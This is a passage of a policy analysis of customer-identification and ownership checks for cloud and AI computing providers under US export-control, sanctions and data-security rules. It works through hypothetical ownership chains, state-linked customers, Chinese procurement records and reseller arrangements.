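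Providers could also let most customers in and verify those who behave suspiciously. The industry has preferred something like this since the 2021 consultation. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the Information Technology Industry Council told BIS at the time that providers already used automated tools to compare an account's activity with its past behavior. CCIA, BSA and the Chamber of Commerce all preferred the proposal's exemption for good anti-abuse practices over customer identification, though they wanted clearer rules on how to qualify.

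Verifying only customers who behave suspiciously catches abusers both domestic and foreign, and leaves most honest customers alone. But the suspicious behavior may be the attack itself. Voci cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that in 2023 intruders took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to others, and 2 minutes in the fastest case. If the cloud provider asked for a passport the next morning, it would be too late to prevent much, and the hacker could abandon the account.

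The same difficulty affects BSA's request that customers be able to use their accounts while verification is pending. BSA feared that customers would go to foreign providers if they had to wait. The proposal would let a provider instead restrict or closely monitor new accounts until the check is complete.

Verifying customers only when they act suspiciously works even less well for AI computing. Training a large model isn't abuse, and the Coalition maintains that infrastructure providers cannot see what their customers run. A provider can see that someone has rented a great many GPUs, but verifying customers on that basis would be a test of size rather than suspicious behavior.

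The Chamber proposed verifying only customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting those from allies and trade partners. A joint letter from trade associations, including CCIA (2024), suggested a similar limit for the reports on large AI models. The Chamber's proposal would spare the Canadian dentist, but it would make sorting customers harder because an impostor could avoid the check by posing as Canadian as well as American. Some exporters already have to do similar sorting. A US rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants for certain chip export licenses to list remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

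A provider could also accept a digital credential that proves one fact, such as residence in the United States, and reveals nothing else about the customer. BIS asked for comments on digital identification and such privacy-protecting methods. Proof of residence would work for the Chinese student in California, but the American in Shanghai would need a credential showing his citizenship.

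## Who owns a corporate customer

A company can pass an identity check without the provider learning who is behind it. The business register shows that the company exists, when it was formed and its postal address. It may name a director, but that person may work for a firm that sets up companies and sit on hundreds of other boards. The shareholder may be another company, registered somewhere that doesn't publish shareholders. These records can all be true and properly checked and still leave an investigator who obtains them after an attack with nobody to question.

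The investigator wants to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The term comes from trust law, which distinguishes the person who benefits from a property from the person who holds title to it. Under the 2024 proposed rule, a provider would collect the same details about a corporate customer's beneficial owners as about the customer itself, and would verify the identities of the foreign owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the executive order behind the proposal covers foreign "persons", which includes individuals and entities.

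For export controls on AI computing, a provider usually needs to identify the customer's ultimate parent company. The remote access rule restricts companies based on where they or their parents are headquartered, so the name of a human owner may not help. American rules use at least four tests of ownership, which can produce four different results for the same customer.

### A customer with no majority owner at the top

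Suppose a Singapore company called Tidewell applies to rent a large cluster of GPUs. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns 60 percent of Tidewell. A software firm headquartered in Hangzhou, China, owns 45 percent of the Cayman company. The firm's founder, who lives in Hangzhou, owns 40 percent of the firm. Small investors, none with more than a few percent, own the rest of all three companies.

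The usual way to measure an indirect share is to multiply the stakes along the chain. The Hangzhou firm has 45 percent of 60 percent, or 27 percent, of Tidewell. The founder has 40 percent of that, or 10.8 percent.

These figures show roughly how much of Tidewell's profit would reach each of them, but they can badly understate how much control each has. The Cayman company has 60 percent of the votes at Tidewell, so it can choose the directors. A block of 45 percent will usually win a vote against scattered small investors, many of whom don't vote, so the Hangzhou firm can probably direct the Cayman company. For the same reason, the founder can probably direct the firm. He may therefore control Tidewell while being entitled to only about a tenth of its profit.

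### An individual with 25 percent or substantial control

The 2024 proposed rule defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer's ownership interests, or who exercises substantial control over it. The Hangzhou firm owns 27 percent of Tidewell but isn't an individual, and the founder's indirect stake of 10.8 percent is below the threshold. A provider that multiplied the stakes could correctly record that no individual owns 25 percent of Tidewell.

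Even without a long chain of ownership, a company may have no 25 percent owner. If five friends own a company equally, each has 20 percent.

The words "owns or controls" allow another reading. If the founder controls the firm and the firm controls the Cayman company, he controls the whole 60 percent stake in Tidewell, which is far above the threshold. He might also qualify through "substantial control", but BIS asked commenters how to define that phrase. The Treasury's company-reporting rules use a similar pair of tests and count senior officers as having substantial control. Under that definition, Tidewell's chief executive would be a beneficial owner regardless of his shareholding. An investigator would then have at least one person to question, though someone else might actually run the company.

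### Ownership of half or more

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a sanctions list of people and organizations whose property is blocked and with whom Americans generally may not deal. It also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company itself is not listed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this test for exports in September 2025. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that need a license to receive certain American goods and technology. The agency's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, usually called the Affiliates Rule, extends those restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Previously, BIS did not apply a parent's restrictions to a legally separate subsidiary, even if the parent owned all of it.

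Suppose the Hangzhou firm is on the Entity List. An exporter would apply the 50 percent line to each link in the chain of ownership, not to the firm's 27 percent share of Tidewell. BIS follows OFAC's method for chains of companies, as Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) explains. If listed parties own at least half of a company, the rule covers that company, and its own holdings then count in full.

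The Hangzhou firm's 45 percent stake in the Cayman company is below the rule's threshold, so the rule doesn't cover the Cayman company, and none of the Cayman company's 60 percent stake in Tidewell counts as listed ownership. If the firm bought another 5 percent of the Cayman company, the rule would cover both it and Tidewell, even though the firm's multiplied share of Tidewell would rise only from 27 to 30 percent. The result would be the same if another listed company held the extra 5 percent, because the rule adds listed parties' stakes together.

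According to the National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*, a company isn't automatically covered when a listed party has board seats or management rights but no ownership, although the exporter may need to look more closely. But ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* notes that exporters cannot deal with a company they have reason to know is fronting for a listed party in a prohibited transaction, regardless of who owns the company.

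An exporter that knew of the 45 percent stake also couldn't ship right away. A large minority stake held by a listed party is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve first, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025). Once the exporter knows of a listed owner, the rule also creates "an affirmative duty to determine the percentage of ownership" (quoted in Squire Patton Boggs, 2025).

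For Tidewell, the exporter would have to show that other listed parties hold less than 5 percent of the Cayman company. Since the Hangzhou firm already has 45 percent, that means identifying the unlisted owners of more than 50 of the remaining 55 percentage points. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that nobody can comply without information on owners all the way to the top. An exporter who leaves the question open takes a risk, because he can violate the Entity List restrictions without knowing it.

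The Affiliates Rule is currently suspended. It took effect on 29 September 2025, but BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China paused its export controls on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, the truce's new end date, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. The National Law Review expects it to remain a bargaining chip, so a provider can't safely assume that the rule will return or that it will stay suspended. OFAC's rule applies whether or not the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

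The two 50 percent rules are similar, but they affect cloud providers differently. The Affiliates Rule covers exports of goods, software and technology, so it would matter if Tidewell bought chips, but not if it rented servers that stay in the provider's building. Sanctions also cover services, so an American provider may not rent even a small server to a company half owned by blocked persons. But the Entity List and OFAC's list are separate, and a firm on the first is often not on the second.

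The Affiliates Rule also excludes American companies, but OFAC's rule doesn't. If Tidewell were registered in Delaware, the Affiliates Rule wouldn't cover it even if the Hangzhou firm owned every share.

### The ultimate parent, and any ownership at all

The license requirement in the remote access rule depends on the ultimate parent. Tidewell's immediate parent is clearly the Cayman company, but whether the chain continues to Hangzhou depends on what makes one company the parent of another.

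If a parent must own a majority, the ownership chain stops at the Cayman company, and the provider has to find out where that company has its headquarters. It may be outside the Cayman Islands, since many holding companies have only a registered address there. If the directors meet and make all their decisions in Hangzhou, there is a fair argument that the headquarters is in Hangzhou.

If practical control is enough, the Hangzhou firm is the ultimate parent, and giving Tidewell access above the threshold requires a license. Holland & Knight think the note on customer checks uses "ultimate parent" broadly, to cover control as well as ownership. A supplier would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading here, because the rule treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and a 45 percent stake alongside scattered small investors makes control from Hangzhou quite probable.

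The founder can't be the ultimate parent on either reading because he isn't a company.

Note 3 itself has the broadest of the four tests, which is any ownership or control from a restricted country. It sets no minimum percentage, so it covers both the firm and the founder. It would also cover a pensioner in Chengdu who held ten shares in the firm, because his stake, multiplied down the chain, would be tiny but not zero. Almost any customer with a large listed company among its owners would have some shareholder in China. In practice, a data center will have to choose a minimum stake below which it stops asking, with little guidance from the text.

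The table assumes that the Hangzhou firm is on the Entity List where the test requires a listed owner.

| Test | Would it pick out the Hangzhou firm? | Would it pick out the founder? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual with 25 percent or substantial control (2024 proposed rule) | No, because it is not an individual | Not by his 10.8 percent share, but yes if he has control |
| Half or more owned by listed parties (OFAC's rule and the Affiliates Rule) | No, because its stake in the Cayman company is below 50 percent | No, and listing him would not change this, because he owns only 40 percent of the firm |
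| Ultimate parent (remote access rule) | Only if control without a majority makes it a parent | No, because he is not a company |
| Any ownership or control from a restricted country (Note 3) | Yes | Yes |

Tidewell could therefore truthfully answer two common questions, "Does anyone own 25 percent of you?" and "Does a listed party own half of you?", without the provider learning anything about Hangzhou. If the provider instead asked for a chart of the whole chain, with the percentage at each link and the name of whoever can appoint the directors, an honest chart would reveal the connection to Hangzhou. The provider could then apply whichever test the law required. Such a chart is accurate only until the next sale of shares, and providers need to interpret it differently when the owner at the top is a government.

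### When researchers asked for anonymous companies

The best evidence on how easily people can hide behind companies comes from *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014), which tested the firms that form and sell companies to order. Under international standards, these firms should establish who their customers are, usually from certified identity documents. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries.

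Some emails came from an apparently low-risk customer in a small rich country. In others, the sender's nationality and line of work suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered extra money for confidentiality. The emails were assigned to firms at random, so a difference in the replies could be attributed to the wording.

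Of the firms that replied, 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules didn't make them more likely to comply, and offering them extra money made them noticeably less likely to ask for certified documents. Many firms also barely reacted to customers who looked like obvious risks.

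In a later study, *Banking Bad?*, the same three researchers approached banks around the world on behalf of shell companies, which have no real business of their own, and varied how risky the company appeared. The banks generally treated risky and safe applicants much alike, even though they have had decades of practice at assessing risk and regulators fine them for mistakes. That is discouraging for the 2024 proposed rule, which would let each cloud provider design its checks around its own assessment of risk.

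A certificate of incorporation is good evidence that a company exists but weak evidence that anyone ever established who owns it. The firm that formed Tidewell's Cayman parent was more likely to have asked for a passport than a firm that formed a Delaware company, even though a cloud provider might instinctively examine the company from the tax haven more closely.

The experiments don't show how cloud providers would behave. They measured how firms answered an email, so a firm that asked for nothing at first might have asked later, and one that asked for a passport might have accepted a forged one. The percentages leave out the many firms that never replied, some of which may have been suspicious of the email. The first study is also more than ten years old, and several countries have tightened their rules since.

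A firm that sells companies may deal with a customer only once, while a cloud provider bills its customer every month and can watch how he manages the account. But a customer who rents thousands of GPUs is worth far more than the fee for forming a company. If a modest premium made company sellers less careful, a salesman with a large cluster to fill would probably be less careful too.

### What ownership registers can supply

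A provider checking Tidewell would start with Singapore's public business register, which would show the Cayman company as a shareholder. Singapore also collects the names of the people who control its companies, but only the authorities can see them. The Cayman Islands don't publish the names of shareholders. The provider could therefore trace ownership only as far as the Cayman company and would have to ask Tidewell for the rest of the chain.

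The United States nearly had a full register of its own. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). It also defined a beneficial owner as someone who owns at least 25 percent of a company or has substantial control over it. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report. In March 2025 it issued an interim final rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and they could leave out owners who were US persons. FinCEN said that a final rule would follow, so details of the exemption may have changed since.

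The exemption matters less to cloud providers than it might seem, because the law never gave them access to the ownership register. Only government agencies and, with the customer's consent, financial institutions could use it. But the exemption does leave investigators worse off. If a hacker rents a server through a Delaware company, the provider will have the company's name, but the owner's name may not be in Delaware's public records or the federal register. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have to find out whether an American company has a foreign beneficial owner. They could only take the company's word or demand its share records.

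European Union countries have central registers of beneficial owners, and for a few years anyone could search them. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this open access interfered too much with the privacy of the people listed. Newer EU law gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists who cover financial crime, or those who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. A cloud provider might qualify on the second ground, but its real concern would be hacking or export controls, which don't fit that ground well.

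From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will define a beneficial owner the same way in every member state, as someone who holds 25 percent or more of a company or controls it by other means. The European Commission can set a lower threshold, normally 15 percent at most, for riskier kinds of company. The regulation also settles the question the American proposal leaves open, by multiplying stakes along a chain and separately counting anyone who controls a company that itself holds a large enough direct stake. If Tidewell were a European company, the founder's 10.8 percent wouldn't make him a beneficial owner, but control of the Cayman company would.

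The regulation places duties on banks, accountants, estate agents and similar businesses, but not on cloud providers. Providers may still benefit indirectly, since a European customer will already have had to assemble its ownership records for its bank. Liang (2026) reports in *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* that EU authorities are also drafting common standards for checking identity documents and digital credentials. Those standards would help a provider confirm that a named owner is a real person, which is easier than confirming that that person is the owner.

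A more basic weakness of registers is that they mostly contain what companies report about themselves. A false entry can still be useful, because prosecutors can bring charges over the lie and a provider can compare the entry with the customer's own ownership chart. But a match often shows only that the company made the same claim in both places.

### Whether cloud sign-up can bear these checks

BSA's objection to looking up every customer's owners is strong for small accounts. People open cloud accounts in minutes, and many are worth a few dollars a month. Tracing Tidewell's owners could take days and require documents from three countries. No provider would do that for a customer who wanted one server to host a website, and a rule requiring it would mostly drive small companies away.

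The usual reply is to reserve ownership checks for large corporate accounts, and the costs support this. The National Law Review estimates that the threshold in the remote access rule equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting that many would cost about $1.1 million a month. The most expensive bank reviews in the survey that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited cost $4,500 each, about 0.4 percent of one month's bill. Customers of that size also tend to negotiate contracts and undergo credit checks, so asking for an ownership chart would hardly delay them.

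This works well for controlling AI computing but does little to help trace hackers, who can rent a small server through a company as easily as in their own names. For small corporate accounts, a provider could instead verify the one person who opens the account and answers for it. That person may be a hired director, but the check costs little, and an investigator would at least know whom to visit.

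A limit based on size also has a weakness, because a group could stay below it by renting through several companies. The provider could add their accounts together only if it knew who owned them, so applying the limit would require the same information that it was meant to spare small customers from giving.

The provider can deal with part of this with one question on a form, asking every corporate customer to name its parent, if it has one, and any related companies that already hold accounts. Honest groups would answer, and the provider could ask them for a full ownership chart once their combined rentals became large. Dishonest groups would lie, but the provider would still have reason to ask who owns several new companies if they shared a payment source or an administrator and together rented a great deal of computing power.

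## State-owned and state-affiliated customers

Tracing a customer's ownership sometimes leads to a government instead of a person. No individual owns 25 percent of a ministry, so a provider applying the 2024 proposed rule could confirm that the ministry exists and correctly record that it has no beneficial owner. The provider might name the minister as the person with substantial control, but the ministry would keep the account after that minister left office.

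A government can also direct an organization while owning little or none of it, and a test based on ownership percentage can't detect this. The government can appoint the head of a research institute, pay most of the institute's budget, or be the only buyer of its work. In a company, it may hold a special share that carries a veto but almost no claim on the profits.

### Four kinds of state customer, and a friendly one

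Government bodies include ministries, armed forces and state-run laboratories. If the weather bureau of a Chinese province wants to rent GPUs for forecasting, a provider can easily establish who the customer is. It is harder to establish what the bureau will do with the GPUs and whether another part of the government will use them.

A government can usually replace the board of a company it majority-owns, even if the company otherwise behaves like its private competitors. Suppose a Chinese city owns 60 percent of a carmaker, and the carmaker's wholly owned design subsidiary in Munich rents GPUs to simulate crashes.

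A minority state investor may have a lot of influence or almost none. Suppose a Chinese state fund holds 15 percent of a Singapore robotics company and appoints one of its five directors. The shareholders' agreement might allow that director to veto the budget or only to attend meetings. A cloud provider would have to read the agreement to find out.

Private companies can also work for states. For example, a satellite-imaging company in Kuala Lumpur could be wholly owned by its Malaysian founder but earn most of its income from the Chinese navy. Its ownership chart would show no connection to China.

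Suppose a pension fund owned by the Norwegian government rents GPUs to test investment strategies. Formally, it looks like a Chinese state fund, so only a judgment about the country can separate the two. The United States makes some of these judgments one organization at a time. According to Holland & Knight, the remote access rule requires a license for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. An Abu Dhabi fund building a data center would need to know whether it was preapproved.

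### What Chinese tender documents show

Chinese public bodies often advertise their purchases, so outsiders have some evidence of what they rent. In August 2024, Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from the previous year and found at least 11 state-linked entities seeking restricted American technology through the cloud. The table draws on Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, Azure is Microsoft's, and the A100 and H100 are Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from export to China.

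| Buyer | What it sought | Sum in yuan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing for its language model | 184,000 | The lab says it did not buy |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | AWS account for using the AI model Claude 3 | 600,000 | Bought, according to the tender |
| Shenzhen University | AWS servers with A100 and H100 chips | 200,000 | Bought |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to A100 clusters | 85,000 | Bought, but AWS says no restricted chips were used |
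| Chongqing Changan Automobile | OpenAI's models on Azure | Not given | Unconfirmed |
| Sichuan University | OpenAI's models on Azure | Not given | Tender names a supplier |
| Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | A Chinese supplier filled the order |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s for four months | 196,000 | Bought |
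| Tsinghua University | At least 10 servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 | Tsinghua chose a supplier |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s | Not given | Unconfirmed |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year account with access to A100s | Not given | The buyer chose a supplier |

The six sums total roughly $250,000, including the purchase that Zhejiang Lab says it abandoned. The rentals broke no American rule at the time, according to the main Reuters story, which VOA republished as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. All four buyers that named AWS used Chinese intermediaries.

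The documents are weaker evidence about American cloud companies than a count of eleven buyers would imply. Only six of the buyers named an American cloud service, and three of those wanted AI models rather than rented chips. Of the remaining three, Zhejiang Lab says it dropped its plan, and AWS disputes the Fujian case. Shenzhen University, which spent about $28,000, is the only undisputed case of a buyer renting restricted chips from an American cloud. The five buyers that did not name an American service may have rented chips already inside China, where an American identity check would not apply.

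Newer evidence covers the Chinese military itself. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the military published over three years. Most of the requests for American computing power were for chips to install on site, but several were for cloud computing. In July 2024, one unit asked for 10 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour) from a supplier that could provide A100s or an older Nvidia chip. McFaul and Bresnick say the documents can't show how much American hardware the military actually uses.

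In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* identified at least seven universities with military ties that were seeking Nvidia's newer H200 chips. Two of them, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, are on the US Entity List and wanted to rent the chips. Many requests were for small quantities, such as one eight-chip server. Bloomberg found no violations of export controls and couldn't tell whether any of the universities got the chips.

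Nvidia told Bloomberg it would be "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on a few dozen second-hand GPUs. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, replied in effect that one server with such GPUs is enough to adapt an open AI model for weapons or cyber operations. Both could be right, since a military can find a server useful without relying on it.

A rule that starts at the remote access rule's threshold, about 758 H100s, would miss most of the state bodies in these records, including some with military ties, because their purchases were too small. By the export-control measure, an H200 is about as powerful as an H100, so eight H200s come to about 1 percent of the threshold. Of the eleven purchases in the Reuters study, only the USTC order would clearly exceed it. An A100 counts for a little under a third of an H100, so the 4,000 A100s in that order equal about 1,260 H100s.

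Using tender records, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It notes that the true quantities could be much larger, because tender records leave out secret purchases and anything a buyer didn't advertise. The count covers only hardware purchases, so it is weak evidence about renting.

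### How existing rules treat state links

The Entity List identifies entities by name, which makes it the most flexible of the existing tools. BIS can list the weather bureau, the Munich subsidiary or the imaging company in Kuala Lumpur without showing that anyone owns a particular percentage. BIS can also use intelligence that no cloud provider has. But a provider that relies on the list has to wait for BIS to add a name. The USTC institute's supplier had filled the order by April 2024, before BIS added the university to the list in May.

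A listed body can also work through unlisted companies. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that since 2022 at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids to supply organizations placed on the Entity List for their military ties. One of the customers was a military unit. The records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products, but a provider that screens only the supplier's name can miss the listed organization it supplies.

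The US Justice Department has a broader scheme with a different purpose. Its data security program, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give certain countries access to large sets of sensitive data about Americans, or to data linked to the US government. The department's *Data Security Program* (2025) lists these countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The program doesn't regulate the rental of computing power as such.

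The program restricts dealings with the governments of these six countries and with "covered persons". The regulation, the Department of Justice's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), defines China to include every political subdivision, agency and instrumentality, so the weather bureau counts as part of the country. A foreign company is a covered person if it is organized or has its principal place of business in one of the six countries, or if one of those governments or other covered persons own at least half of it. Foreign individuals are covered if they live mainly in one of the countries, or if they are employees or contractors of its government or of a covered company.

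These classes apply automatically, and the department expects companies to look for covered persons who aren't on its published list. It can also designate anyone, including an American, whom it finds to be controlled or directed by such a government or acting on that government's behalf.

The contractor class has a gap. If the founder in Kuala Lumpur had signed the navy's contract in his own name, he and the company he owns would both be covered. Because the company signed it, neither is covered unless the department designates them. US persons are also covered only by designation, so the Chinese carmaker's design subsidiary would have to be designated if the carmaker had put it in Delaware instead of Munich.

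Private companies can set their own rules. In August 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, told Reuters that a Chinese company's subsidiary could use Claude if it was in a supported country. Anthropic reversed that policy a year later. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes organizations, wherever they operate, if their ownership puts them under control from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China. This includes any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

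The Justice Department would count a fifty-fifty joint venture between a Chinese and a German company as a covered person, even if it were registered and run in Germany. The venture would not meet Anthropic's threshold of "more than 50%", though Anthropic might still exclude it under the wider wording about control.

The table compares the five customers, assuming that each rents enough computing power from a foreign data center to exceed the threshold in the remote access rule.

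| Customer | License needed under the remote access rule? | Within the Justice Department's program? | Excluded by Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese provincial weather bureau | Probably | Yes, as part of the Chinese state | Yes, because of its location |
| Munich subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carmaker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore company with a 15 percent Chinese state investor | No, if the fund has no control | Only by designation | Only if the stake brings control |
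| Malaysian-owned company working for the Chinese navy | Only if the work counts as access "for" a restricted company | Only by designation | Not on ownership grounds |
| Norwegian government pension fund | No | No | No |

The remote access rule probably covers the weather bureau. This is uncertain because most accounts of the rule describe restricted "companies", though Holland & Knight also write of "entities". But it would be strange for BIS to require a license for a Chinese retailer and not for the Chinese navy, so a data center should assume that the rule covers public bodies.

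State ownership has little effect on the clear results in the table. A private Chinese carmaker's subsidiary in Munich would get the same three answers as the state-owned one, because the answers depend on where the parent company is. In the Singapore and Kuala Lumpur cases, where the state link is the only reason for concern, the results mostly depend on someone's judgment.

The US Federal Communications Commission sets a lower threshold for minority stakes, counting 10 percent as ownership. Under an order it adopted in January 2026, nearly all its license holders must declare whether a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs them. Mondaq's *FCC Adopts New Foreign Adversary Attestation and Disclosure Rules* adds that those who answer yes must disclose every holding of 5 percent or more. The state investor's stake in the Singapore company would be large enough to count as ownership. This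 approach relies on the company, which knows its shareholders, so the provider does not have to guess. But it treats a passive investor with a 10 percent stake like one who runs the company.

### Whether a state link is a fair warning sign

People who treat state affiliation as a warning sign usually argue that a government can make an organization it controls hand over data, share computing power or work for the military. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with intelligence services regardless of what their staff want. If so, that is a reason to worry about every company under Chinese control, not state-owned ones in particular.

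McFaul and Bresnick found Chinese military requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other commercial developers, for uses such as coordinating groups of unmanned vehicles. As far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. A check for state ownership could therefore flag a state-owned coal mine but pass a private company whose model the military later adopts.

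Much of the burden of a check for state ownership would fall on ordinary firms in economies with large state sectors. The French state owns the electricity company EDF, the Norwegian state owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor, and a Singapore state investor owns about half of Singapore Airlines. A provider that treated state ownership as suspicious would question all three more closely than the navy's contractor in Kuala Lumpur. Limiting the check to a few countries would spare these firms, but it wouldn't help much within China, where the state runs so many ordinary institutions that the Reuters list includes a vocational college and a coal research institute.

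Turning customers away can also be expensive. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic also feared that Chinese companies would use its models to build competing ones, so its decision doesn't show that the security benefit alone was worth that much.

State affiliation seems a fair reason to ask a customer more questions, but too crude a reason to refuse service. A provider could ask large customers whether a government owns or funds them or appoints their leaders, and whether any military or intelligence body will use or pay for the work. The second answer matters more because it would distinguish a state weather bureau from a navy contractor, which no shareholding test can do.

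The contractor might lie, but a provider can check the contractor's answer against public tender records, as journalists have done. This works only if the provider knows whose name to search for. In the Shenzhen University case, AWS may have seen only the intermediary's name.

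## Customers reached through resellers and marketplaces

Most customers who rent through an intermediary have ordinary reasons. A reseller may bill in the local currency, answer the phone in the customer's language or bundle the servers with other services. But the company that owns the machines then has the intermediary's name on record and may not have the customer's. The kind of intermediary determines what else the company can see.

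### What each party can see

An authorized reseller rents out the provider's machines and bills its own customers. Sometimes the provider opens a separate account for each of those customers, so it has at least a name for each machine. In other arrangements, the reseller runs everything through its own account, so the provider sees one large customer while the reseller holds the names and payment details.

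A managed-service firm runs computer systems for its clients. A chain of dental clinics might pay one to keep its booking system online. The firm would rent servers from a cloud provider, install the software and handle every login, so the provider would see only the firm's staff. The firm usually knows its client better than a reseller would, because it works on the client's systems.

A GPU marketplace is a website that matches people who own GPUs with people who want to rent them. The hosts range from small data centers to hobbyists with four graphics cards in a garage. A host can see that a job is running and how heavily it uses the cards, but may know the renter only by a username. The marketplace handles sign-up and payment, so its operator knows more about the renter than the host does, but less about the machine.

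In an arrangement called colocation, a data center houses servers that belong to its tenants. The landlord supplies space, power and cooling. It knows how much electricity each tenant uses and who enters the building, but it normally can't log in to the servers and has no list of the tenant's customers. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, recognized that different parties may own a data center, guard the building, own the servers, protect them from intruders and use the computing power.

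A data centre landlord that distrusts its tenant can still end the lease. Bridge Data Centres had reserved 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of supplying Nvidia chips to China. In February 2026, Bridge told its lenders that Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company, would take over all of that capacity. The notice gave no reason, but people familiar with the matter connected the decision to a US investigation of Megaspeed's ownership, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg reporting. Eviction can make investigators' work harder, though, because a tenant that owns its servers can move them elsewhere, and the landlord may not know where.

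### Who would verify under the 2024 proposal

The 2024 proposed rule would divide the work according to where the seller is and whom it buys from.

| Seller | Duty to verify |
|---|---|
| American company renting out its own machines | Must verify its foreign customers |
| American reseller | Has the same duty, but may adopt the program of the provider it buys from |
| Foreign reseller with an account at an American provider | Must verify its foreign customers, because the American provider has to require it |
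| Foreign company that rents from a foreign reseller and rents on to others | No clear duty |
| Foreign subsidiary of an American provider, renting out its own machines | No duty |
| American data center that only houses tenants' servers | Probably no duty, because it supplies no computing |

The arrangement for American resellers spares small firms the work of writing a program from scratch, but nobody knows how many such firms there are. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that the department based its estimate for small businesses on about 1,800 telecommunications resellers and admitted it had no data on how many of them sell IaaS.

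The government would act on foreign resellers through their American providers, because it has little direct power over a company in, say, Warsaw. The Warsaw company would then face the sorting problem that American providers complained about. It would have to verify its Polish customers but not its American ones, so it would need a way to tell which customers are American.

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed letting the Secretary of Commerce restrict or forbid accounts. This power would also cover foreign resellers with a pattern of offering American IaaS that others use for cyberattacks, and whole countries with a significant number of such resellers. An honest reseller could therefore lose access to American IaaS because of other resellers in its country. The proposal would also let an American provider apply to exempt a foreign reseller that had good practices against abuse.

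Foreign subsidiaries fall outside the duty because they aren't US persons. Respondents to the 2021 consultation had argued for this limit, saying the executive order went no further. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a German subsidiary that holds an account with its American parent and rents the parent's servers to customers seems to fit the definition of a foreign reseller. The exclusion matters most when the subsidiary owns the machines, as it might for a data center in Frankfurt.

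The proposal works badly for marketplaces. It treats any US person who offers IaaS as a provider, so a hobbyist in Ohio who rents out four graphics cards might have to run a customer identification program. If he lists his cards on a marketplace based in Estonia, the marketplace might count as his foreign reseller, in which case he would have to make it verify its customers. BIS presumably didn't intend this. It would make more sense to require the marketplace to verify renters, since it deals with them and already takes their payments, but an American rule could reach a foreign marketplace only through its American hosts or suppliers.

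### Following one request along the chain

Suppose an intruder breaks into a clinic's network from a server owned by an American cloud company. The company rents the server to a reseller in Warsaw, which rents it to a web agency in Tbilisi, which rents it to the intruder. An American investigator has the server's IP address and the time of the attack.

If a cloud company kept its logs, it can respond to a court order by finding the account that held a particular IP address at a particular minute. When the customer bought through a reseller, that account belongs to the reseller. The company can therefore comply fully with the order and still identify only the reseller, for example a business in Warsaw.

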